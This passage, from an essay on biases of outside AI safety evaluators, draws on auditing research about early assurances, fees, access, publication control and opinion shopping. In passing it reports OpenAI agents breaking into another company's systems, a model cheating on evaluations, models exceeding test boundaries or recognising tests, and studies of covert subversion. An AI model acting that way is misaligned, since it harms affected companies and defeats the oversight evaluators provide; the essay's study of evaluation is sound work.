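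The agents knew their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their average valuation was $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, 57% of agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right. Telling an evaluator to be objective, or rewarding accuracy, may therefore not be enough to prevent bias.

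Every agent in these two experiments had both taken a side and given a report before making the private valuation, so the results can't show how much of the bias came from the report. Moore and colleagues' first experiment suggests that taking a side is enough to produce some bias. It gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounting in 29% of cases, against 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. None had made an earlier statement to the company or the investor. Whether auditors judged the company's accounting before or after working out their own answer made no significant difference. That is mild evidence against the idea that simply giving one answer determines the next, at least within a few minutes and when nobody has acted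 on the first answer.

Developers usually have test results and an opinion about them before an outside evaluator starts work. *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (Earley, Hoffman and Joe, 2008) studied auditors who knew how serious management considered a weakness in the company's internal financial controls. This knowledge shifted the auditors' initial assessments, and the experiment's design showed that they were not relying on management's view intentionally. The influence weakened when auditors had to assess and write down how likely the weakness was to affect the accounts and how large the effect would be. An early assurance may therefore partly repeat the developer's own opinion, and the developer may take it as independent confirmation.

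In the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, published earnings affected auditors who identified less strongly with their profession, but had no significant effect on the main measure among those who identified more strongly. In *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, Zhou (2018) tested two ways to reduce bias in auditors' judgement. Bhaskar and colleagues report that reminding auditors of what they found worthwhile in their job reduced the bias, but making them more accountable did not. Accountability is the more obvious remedy, so this result is a reason not to assume too readily that it will work on AI evaluators.

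### When pressure makes auditors stricter

An earlier experiment on published figures suggested the opposite. Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003), in *The Effect of Quality Assessment and Directional Goal Commitment on Auditors' Assessment*, asked auditors about a disputed way of recording revenue. As Bhaskar and colleagues describe the study, some auditors learned that the company had already used the method in two published quarterly statements, and others that it had not. The first group felt more pressure to accept the method but was less likely to accept it. Auditors were more lenient when they were committed to reaching the company's preferred answer, and publication reduced that commitment.

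In *The Effects of Auditor Affinity for Client and Perceived Client Pressure on Auditor Proposed Adjustments*, Koch and Salterio (2017) offer the explanation that people can talk themselves into a convenient conclusion only while they still feel objective, and that strong, obvious pressure makes this difficult. In their experiment with German auditors, liking the client made auditors more lenient, but feeling strong pressure from the client made them propose larger corrections. Koch and Salterio then reanalysed the American data from 2003 and, according to the Smith School of Business, found the same pattern: the more pressure auditors perceived, the less willing they were to accept the client's method.

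Bhaskar and colleagues argue that publishing earnings before the audit was finished was unusual when Kadous and colleagues ran their study, and so felt like improper pressure, but has since become normal. The ratings of pressure fit this account, averaging above 6 on a seven-point scale in the older study and 5.36 among auditors with published earnings in the newer one. But the two experiments used different accounting problems and auditors with different levels of experience, and Bhaskar and colleagues knew the earlier result when they made their prediction. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varies how normal the pressure seems and keeps everything else the same.

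If it is right, a developer's routine, friendly question about how the review is going could bias the finding more than an angry call from its chief executive, because an evaluator would probably recognise the call as an attempt to influence the result.

There is also evidence from real audits that audit firms sometimes look hard for their own mistakes. When a company may have to restate its accounts, the firm that approved them sends in a team to re-examine the evidence for its original opinion. According to the University of Notre Dame's *To Restate or Not Restate*, the researcher Ricchiute found that these teams looked for evidence against that opinion, especially when the stakes were very high, although earlier research had suggested they would look for support for it. By then, *L* in the rule is large, because other people are already investigating and a second mistake would be hard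 to hide. The board of directors also has its own team going through the same evidence.

Outside scrutiny may have a similar effect on ordinary audits. *The Impact of Changes in the Reporting Environment on the Disposition of Proposed Audit Adjustments* covers 458 corrections that auditors at a Big Four firm proposed in 163 audits during 2002, when investors and regulators were watching the profession more closely. The auditors waived a much smaller share than auditors in earlier studies had. Much else changed over those years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scrutiny.

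Auditors who evaluate a short series of mixed evidence can give the latest items more weight, and experience reduces this tendency, according to *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994). An inexperienced evaluator might therefore overreact to a bad result on the last day. However, Church (1991), in *An examination of the effect that commitment to a hypothesis has on auditors' evaluations*, had already criticized earlier experiments that found auditors quick to change their minds, because those experiments had not put auditors in situations where they were likely to become committed to a hypothesis. An evaluator who has given an early assurance is in such a situation.

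Evaluators can also become more lenient after an early criticism. Bucaro and Estep (2022) found that auditors accepted more aggressive financial reporting from a client after they had reported a material weakness in its financial controls than after they had reported none. They attribute this to *licensing*, in which people who have just done something strict or virtuous feel freer to be lax. In a second experiment, a prompt about the goal of audit quality reduced the effect. Similarly, an AI evaluator that reported a serious fault in the first week might be too easy on the repaired model in the third, even if it had given no early assurance.

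### Applying the experiments to AI evaluators

The people in these experiments were auditors and paid volunteers, so the results may not apply to AI evaluators. Researchers could test this directly by giving experienced AI evaluators the same partial results from an invented review and asking half of them, chosen at random, to send the developer a forecast. Everyone would then get the same mixed results from the final week and write a finding. Both groups would have seen the same evidence, so any consistent difference between their findings would come from sending the forecast.

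The bias could be larger in AI reviews than in the accounting experiments because AI evaluators have fewer agreed rules for interpreting results. Moore and colleagues deliberately chose cases that accounting rules did not settle, and AI evaluators meet such cases in their ordinary work. METR had a standard rule for scoring the cheating it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, but many judgements in a review have no such rule, such as whether a half-refusal counts as a refusal.

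The bias could also be smaller. An evaluator that reports the exact number of refusals and publishes the unclear answers lets readers check its conclusion. Some AI evaluators may also gain more from finding a dangerous fault than from confirming that a model is safe, which would lower *F* and make them more willing to report a fail.

### When early and final views agree

An evaluator's final finding should usually match its early assurance even without this bias, because the finding rests partly on the evidence the evaluator had when it gave the assurance. Counting how often the two match is therefore not enough to detect the bias.

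In the earlier example of a 300-trial review, an evaluator with a uniform prior who had seen 270 clean trials had a 90% chance of a clean finish. If the evaluator gave early assurances only at that point, about nine in ten would match the final finding without any bias. In 20 separate reviews, all 20 assurances would match about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). If the evaluator gave assurances after only 100 clean trials, when the chance of a clean finish was 34%, 20 matches in a row would be practically impossible without bias, unless the evaluator had good outside evidence that the safeguards worked.

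The same perfect record could therefore come from a careful evaluator or a badly biased one. To tell them apart, an outsider needs to know how much evidence the evaluator had when it gave each assurance, so any test for reversals that should have happened but didn't requires dated records.

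## Payment, access and control in current AI evaluations

If an evaluator needs something from the developer, it has a reason to give good news early and will find that news harder to take back. AI evaluators need unreleased models, computing power, internal documents, conversations with staff, permission to publish and, in some cases, money. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside their companies, and the negotiations that followed made many of the terms public.

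### Fees and other business

OpenAI says it does not use the crudest payment arrangement, a fee that depends on the evaluator's finding. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside work that includes independent tests, reviews of the company's methods and probing by subject experts. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays these assessors in money or subsidised computing power, whatever they find.

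A ban on contingent fees doesn't remove an evaluator's financial interest in its findings, because an evaluator on a fixed fee may still hope for another contract. As an invented example, suppose the next contract is worth $500,000 to the evaluator, and reporting an unfavourable finding would lower its chance of getting that contract from 90% to 60%. Reporting the finding would then cost it $150,000 on average. If the developer had planned a launch around an early assurance, the developer might be angrier, and the chance might fall to 40% instead. That would cost the evaluator a further $100,000 on average, which is part of the reversal cost.

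The hope of another contract could also lead an evaluator to give an early assurance. A client that asks halfway through the evaluation whether its launch date is safe wants a helpful answer, and saying "we expect so" has no immediate downside for the evaluator.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture combines fees with other business. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic pays for the evaluations directly, although it believes the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Accenture already promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms, so an unfavourable report by its evaluators at Faculty could make it harder for their colleagues to sell Claude. A manager responsible for the whole relationship would have a reason to reassure Anthropic before the evaluators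 had finished.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September, the same day as the researchers' open letter on independence. Accenture appears to fail the letter's condition that an evaluator should have no other significant business with AI companies. It may well meet the other two conditions, since Anthropic does not own it and nobody has reported that its pay depends on its findings.

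Anthropic argues for choosing Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI and will bring that knowledge to its tests. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, so somebody had to pay for the first attempt. The partnership is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture will evaluate other developers, and Anthropic will use other evaluators. Having several clients makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it could lose business with all of them if it gains a reputation for critical reports.

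### Free access and the hope of more

METR avoids the problem of fees because it "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and the UK AI Security Institute is also among its funders.

Developers do give METR "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several developers provided this access even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. She described METR as "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

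METR depends on developers' cooperation for most of its risk assessments. Of the 22 entries on its own list, 19 were partnerships with developers, and all 19 involved OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which METR could test without the companies' involvement. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped cooperating, METR could still test models after their release, but it would lose most of its current work on unreleased ones.

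Losing access could therefore be as serious for METR as losing a contract would be for a commercial evaluator. It might be more serious, because a commercial evaluator can replace a lost fee with money from another client, but only OpenAI can supply its next model. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence made a similar point to Reuters about evaluators with privileged access: "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

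The best evidence that such worries can affect a report comes from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. In August 2026 they published their investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article in The Indian Express, reported that they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions and stood by their findings. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

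METR and Redwood disclosed this themselves, and it involved a published report rather than an early assurance. Their stated worry was about developers in general, not their own next invitation. But if evaluators consider the future of outside review when they word a published report, they could do the same when a developer informally asks for their early impressions.

Unfavourable findings don't always end an evaluator's relationship with a developer. After Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic still gave Apollo a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 the following year, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after the Hugging Face report. An evaluator that knows these cases may expect a smaller reversal cost than the invented figures above. However, both companies were under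 public pressure to show that they welcomed outside review, and a less famous evaluator might not be asked back.

### Equity, donations and job moves

An evaluator that owns a stake in the developer, or hopes the developer will buy it, would have a direct interest in a smooth launch. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. Goodfire later became one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators.

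The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. But a sum of that size is more than 8,000 times Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate of $600,000 for a basic audit, so a rule that covered only fees would miss the much larger financial interest. An evaluator whose owners hoped for such an offer would have a reason to be agreeable throughout the review. The risk to the public is probably lower in Goodfire's case than for an evaluator asked to clear a model for release, because Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems.

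METR has tightened its rules on gifts from people who work at AI companies. In her earlier post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has nonetheless questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

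The prospect of a job at an AI company is harder to regulate than a donation. Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limited its recruiting, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. A tester who hopes to work for the developer may want the developer's staff to remember them as helpful. That tester could informally give an early assurance without the evaluator's managers knowing, and the evaluator's refusal of fees would not prevent this. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The evaluator could reduce the risk by allowing only its review leader to discuss likely findings, but the tester would still have a private interest in pleasing the developer.

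### Control of scope

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on thezvi's account and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits | Possible further work |
|---|---|---|---|
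| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions | A second stage, within the same assessment |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run, within which METR chooses what to investigate | A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, scope not yet agreed |
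| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; selected models and records | About eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Work directed mainly at OpenAI's researchers | None announced |

The last column matters for early assurances because it shows that Transluce and METR will each report on a developer while still wanting something from it. Transluce will finish a six-week assessment knowing that it and OpenAI intend to do a longer one, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. METR will carry out its first assessment while it still has to agree on the scope of the second. Neither fact suggests that either evaluator will soften its findings, and working in two stages is a sensible way to start.

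In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' team and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes, but OpenAI selects them. Follow-up questions about confidential matters go through the company. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable.

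An evaluator that finds these limits too tight has to ask for more during the review, when it is awkward to deliver bad news. It might say, "We expect this to come out well, and the other checkpoints would let us say so with more confidence." The request may be justified, but it contains an early assurance, which gives OpenAI a reason to feel misled if the results from the other checkpoints are bad.

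A narrow scope can also make an early assurance safer to give but easier to misunderstand. An evaluator with access to one training run may be fairly sure after a month that it will report nothing alarming about that run. If the developer takes this as an assurance about the whole model, it is relying on a conclusion the evaluator has not reached.

Critics compared the terms with a September promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-like access. Evaluators cannot use OpenAI's internal Slack channels, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. It described the agreements as a first phase and, in the post quoted by ITPro, said they supported its commitments under the White House AI accord it signed in September.

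### The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI

The disagreement over scope became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

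According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

The two statements may partly be about different things. Meinke was describing the full scope of the assessment as OpenAI understood it, and Chen was describing the access Apollo would get first. If OpenAI intends to give Apollo access to more of its work later, the initial access could be narrow without breaking the agreement. If it doesn't, Apollo has a serious problem, because one of the four claims it agreed to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and records from one training run can't settle that.

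Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo had to assess, and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Although Nightingale made this prediction before the review ended, it is not an early assurance, because it came from an outsider and was unfavourable. It does suggest that an honest evaluator can report which questions it could not assess when the developer controls the scope. Apollo's terms allow this, so it doesn't have to choose between clearing OpenAI and accusing it.

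Meinke's complaint is also some evidence that embedded evaluators will not always try to keep the developer happy, since Apollo criticised OpenAI in public while it still needed more access from it. But Chen's reply shows that OpenAI resented the criticism, which other evaluators may notice. None of the other three evaluators commented to TechCrunch, which covered the dispute. They may have been satisfied, been restricted by their contracts or preferred to negotiate privately.

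### Control of publication

Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish since 2023, though not steadily. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings with anyone outside the developers, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), in July 2025 the company still required prior approval before testers published results from pre-release work, and had the final say on what its system cards included.

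METR got better terms for its early 2026 study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked the four companies for more editorial independence than evaluators had received before. Each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but could not edit the public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

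That summer, METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a private 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

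In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

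Both companies disputed this general account. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether major redactions were made. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. Reuters did not report whether Faculty was a new firm or one Anthropic had worked with before.

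Anthropic's distinction is understandable, since a new evaluator is more likely to misread a result or reveal something by accident. But evaluators then start under close control and can expect more freedom if the relationship goes well. This gives a new firm a reason to be agreeable in its first few reviews, when it also has the least experience of what can go wrong in the last week of testing.

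Apollo's terms with OpenAI let the company ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Redacting evidence can make a critical finding less convincing, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

A separate rule covers what OpenAI's employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo may publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI formally confirms it in an *attestation*. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on one person's faulty memory. It also requires Apollo to show OpenAI which facts it wants to use, probably before it has finished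 writing, and OpenAI will want to know what conclusion they support. Apollo can answer that a fact is relevant to one of the four claims without disclosing how it expects to judge that claim.

An evaluator waiting for permission to publish may be tempted to tell the developer's lawyers, before testing is finished, that "the overall conclusion is positive", because this might get the draft approved sooner. If the last tests then go badly, the evaluator has to ask the same lawyers to approve a worse conclusion.

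### The developers' reasons for control

Developers have good reasons for wanting some of this control. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that competitors would pay a great deal for, and several evaluators work with more than one developer. Technology companies routinely forbid contractors from sharing such information. METR also has its own rules, and *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to known only to a small internal group. An evaluator's rules can reduce the risk of a leak, but the developer would bear most of the loss if one occurred.

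Evaluators sometimes work with models whose safeguards the developer has deliberately lowered, which raises a separate security concern. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a test. Test configurations and controls contributed to the incidents, as did the models' growing capabilities. A developer with no say over how outsiders ran its most capable models would be putting other people's systems at risk.

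These reasons justify a developer's control over technical details and equipment better than control over an evaluator's conclusions. A developer can keep the design of a filter secret and still let an evaluator report that the filter fails. But the evaluator may need to explain how the filter works to convince readers that the failure is serious. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap between technical details and conclusions leads to arguments and redactions.

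Some security measures could also increase the pressure to give early assurances. Developers have discussed having employees observe embedded teams, according to The Indian Express. In the summer pilot, OpenAI had the two outside researchers escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the building. An escort can prevent theft, but may also see the results come in and ask what they mean. Another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make the evaluators more dependent on that company. These risks don't justify abandoning security, but a developer that uses escorts should probably forbid them from asking about the likely finding.

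### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on the developer's employees to explain what the records mean. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators, and OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns.

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing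 an executive's email. She wrote that she had previously needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The leader also strongly agreed with recommendations the three had made, including that OpenAI should stay committed to working with outside researchers. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

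The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the details of the violations, which it may have legal reasons to keep private, and the former employees' accounts of what managers told them are largely unsupported by documents. Korbak said that OpenAI put nothing in writing. The employees may also have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because the information had gone to an evaluator.

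The dismissals could affect later reviews whatever the reason for them. The three warned that former colleagues would become afraid to speak up. If so, employees may stick to authorised meetings and prepared answers. Evaluators would then have fewer informal conversations in which they might let slip an early assurance, but engineers would also have fewer chances to mention problems that the evaluators had not known to ask about. An evaluator might also soften its remarks to protect a helpful contact inside the company. The loss of information seems the greater danger, since an evaluator can still talk to the people who understand the model without giving them forecasts.

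### Whether any evaluator has promised a result

The published accounts of these agreements and disputes don't describe any AI evaluator telling a developer, before a review ended, that the final finding would be favourable. Reuters reported pressure over publication, Apollo complained about access, and METR and Redwood acknowledged that concern for future reviews had affected their drafting. These conflicts of interest and difficult negotiations don't show that anyone promised a result. Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic are a reason to ask whether it gave an early assurance, but they aren't evidence that it did.

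The nearest public example of an early assurance is METR's forecast about later models, in its GPT-5 review. But METR published that forecast, limited it to incremental changes, and then checked whether the next model met that condition. A private remark that the next model will be fine would have none of those protections.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that early assurances are rare. An evaluator could give one in conversation, and neither side would have much reason to publish it. A confidentiality agreement might also prevent an employee who overheard it from disclosing it. If the final finding were favourable, outsiders would have no reason to ask whether there had been an early assurance.

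## Choosing an evaluator after hearing its early view

A developer that can ask one evaluator how a review is likely to end can also ask several, choose the most favourable view, and hire that evaluator or publish what it said. This is called *opinion shopping*, a term from financial auditing, where it usually describes a company that dismisses its auditor to avoid an unfavourable opinion.

Suppose a developer wants an outside finding that a model's safeguards are adequate. It gives three evaluators two days with a checkpoint and asks each what it expects to conclude. Two have doubts about the safeguards, and the third expects to find them adequate. The developer hires the third for a full review and drops the other two, whose confidentiality agreements forbid them to say that they saw the model. The report names one evaluator, and its readers have no way to know about the others. Alternatively,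 the developer could pay all three for full reviews and publish only the most favourable report.

The developer may believe that the two doubters misunderstood the model, and so not think of this as cheating. The third evaluator may not know that anyone else looked at the model.

### How honest evaluators can produce a biased result

Suppose the safeguards are inadequate, and three evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly giving a favourable early view. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. It rises to 67.2% with five evaluators and 89.3% with ten. The bias comes entirely from the developer's choice among them, since no evaluator has lied or become less accurate.

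The full review may still correct the mistake. If the engaged evaluator discovers its error half the time, and evaluators with early doubts never wrongly drop them, a developer that shops among three evaluators gets a wrong favourable finding 24.4% of the time. The rate is 10% for a developer that picks one evaluator at random. Shopping does more harm if the evaluator has something to lose by reversing its early view, because it is then less likely to correct the mistake.

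Shopping for an evaluator also changes how much a favourable report should reassure its readers. Suppose half of all models meet the standard, an evaluator views a model that meets it favourably 80% of the time, and early views never change.

| Situation | Chance that the model falls short |
|---|---|
| The developer chose one evaluator in advance, and it was favourable | 20% |
| The developer consulted three and published one favourable finding without mentioning the others | 33% |
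| The developer disclosed all three views, and one was favourable | 80% |
| The developer disclosed all three views, and two were favourable | 20% |
| The developer disclosed all three views, and all were favourable | 1.5% |

A reader who sees one favourable report and doesn't know about the other two evaluators will put the risk that the model falls short at 20%, when it is actually 33%. If the reader then learns that the other two had doubts, the three views together mean that the model probably falls short.

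Developers should be free to seek a second opinion, because the first evaluator may be wrong about a good model. On the same numbers, an adequate model has a 20% chance of an unfavourable view from any one evaluator, but only a 0.8% chance of one from all three. Disclosing all three views would preserve the benefit of asking again and let readers give less weight to a lone favourable view.

These figures assume that evaluators make independent mistakes. They may instead make the same mistakes, because they use the same public question sets, rely on the same information from the developer, or test a model that recognises tests. If all three always err together, the developer gains nothing by shopping among them, and the chance of a wrong favourable view stays at 20%. If they share a single verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is 34.4%.

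But shared mistakes also make agreement among evaluators less informative. In that last case, all three wrongly approve an inadequate model 10.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% if their mistakes are independent.

Specialised evaluators may have different blind spots, which helps a developer that chooses among them after hearing their early views. If no two of the three evaluators ever make the same mistake at the same time, the chance that one of them makes it rises to 60%. A developer that knew their methods well could pick the evaluator most likely to miss its model's weakness, even without early views.

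Opinion shopping is worthwhile only if evaluators disagree. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which the seller of an asset sees several credit ratings and discloses only the best. Ratings of simple assets are similar, so the seller gains little by shopping, but ratings of complex assets differ enough to make it worthwhile. The published ratings of complex assets are then too high on average, even though each agency's own ratings are unbiased. More competition between agencies makes this worse because the seller has more ratings to choose from. The model explains how inflated ratings could arise from honest ones, but it doesn't measure how often they did.

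A similar calculation works for refusal rates. Suppose a model refuses 88% of dangerous requests and needs 90% to pass. An evaluator that runs 300 randomly chosen prompts has about a 16% chance of measuring 90% or more, and the chance that at least one of three such evaluators does is about 42%. If each ran 4,000 prompts, that chance would be close to zero.

Running more prompts reduces differences due to luck, but evaluators that disagree about what counts as a refusal will still get different results. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating, so two careful evaluators with different counting rules could have given OpenAI very different early views from the same data. AI models are probably more like Skreta and Veldkamp's complex assets than their simple ones.

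### Evidence from company audits

Early American research suggested that opinion shopping did not work. Studies such as Krishnan's (1994) compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first and found that the new opinion was not generally more favourable.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, rejected this comparison. A company in decline may get a worse opinion after changing auditors than it got the year before, but still a better one than its old auditor would have given. In an invented example, its risk of an unfavourable opinion might rise from 30% to 40% if it changes auditors, but to 60% if it keeps the old one.

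Lennox therefore used data on British companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed them. He estimated how likely each company was to receive an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it changed. These estimates were a highly significant predictor of which companies changed auditors. When he left out the companies that stayed, the evidence of opinion shopping disappeared.

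Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. The estimate depends on predictions of opinions that no auditor issued, and it could be wrong if auditors knew about problems that the data did not capture.

The dismissals that Lennox attributed to opinion shopping came significantly later in the reporting period than other dismissals. He suggests that the company may wait until it has a better idea of what its current auditor will conclude, may want to leave the new auditor less time to find problems, or may need longer to find a compliant one. An AI developer could change evaluators shortly before a launch for any of these reasons. In the first case, an early view from the current evaluator would give the developer the information it was waiting for.

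A later study of American companies from 2005 to 2011 also linked late dismissals to shopping, especially where auditors competed strongly for clients. According to the American Accounting Association, 54% of companies that switched late moved to a mid-sized or smaller audit firm, compared with 33% of those that switched early. Another study summarized by the association looked at companies trying to avoid a *going-concern opinion*, in which the auditor doubts that the company can stay in business. Shopping was followed by more misstatements in their accounts, which suggests that the new auditors were missing or accepting real errors.

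Audit committees and shareholders can limit opinion shopping. Lennox found that audit committees were more likely to disapprove of an auditor's dismissal when it was motivated by shopping. But independent members were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved, either by resigning or because managers removed them. Smith and Nichols (1982), whom Lennox cites, found that share prices fell when a company disclosed that it had changed auditors after a disagreement.

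Whether shopping succeeds may also depend on whom the client can replace. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) applied Lennox's method to a long series of Spanish data. It found successful shopping when companies changed audit firms, but no evidence of it when they changed only the partner in charge of the audit. Earlier research in China had found that shopping also succeeded when only the partner changed. This could matter for AI reviews because OpenAI, in many cases, approves the individual members of an evaluator's team, and so might influence the finding without replacing the evaluator. The results from Spain and China conflict, so they don't show whether approving team members would have this effect.

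Some clients that shop around want a more accurate opinion. The Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that switched offices within the same audit firm. The companies tended to choose larger offices with relevant expertise, and the researchers concluded that the companies mostly wanted better information. A developer that replaces a general-purpose evaluator with a specialist in biological weapons might have the same motive.

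Nobody could yet run Lennox's test on AI evaluators, because it needs many reviews with comparable findings. The few public cases don't establish that developers shop for evaluators. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic had a perfect result from an unnamed partner and a worrying interim result from Britain's AISI, and it disclosed both. Anthropic later decided not to give AISI a pre-release version of Mythos 5.1. That would be a form of shopping if Anthropic expected an unfavourable result and chose other evaluators for that reason, but its motive can't be inferred from the decision alone.

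### Rules on consulting a new auditor

An American public company that changes auditors must disclose some of its earlier conversations with the new one under Item 304(a)(2) of Regulation S-K. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2007) sets out a parallel duty for small companies. It applies if the company consulted the new auditor during its last two financial years, or since then, on either of these subjects:

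- how to account for a specific transaction, or what type of audit opinion the company might receive, if the auditor's advice was an important factor in the company's decision
- any matter on which the company had a reportable disagreement with its former auditor, or about which that auditor had given a serious warning

The company must then identify the issues, describe the new auditor's views and file any it received in writing. It must also say whether it consulted the former auditor on the same issues and what that auditor thought. The new auditor can correct the company's account in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

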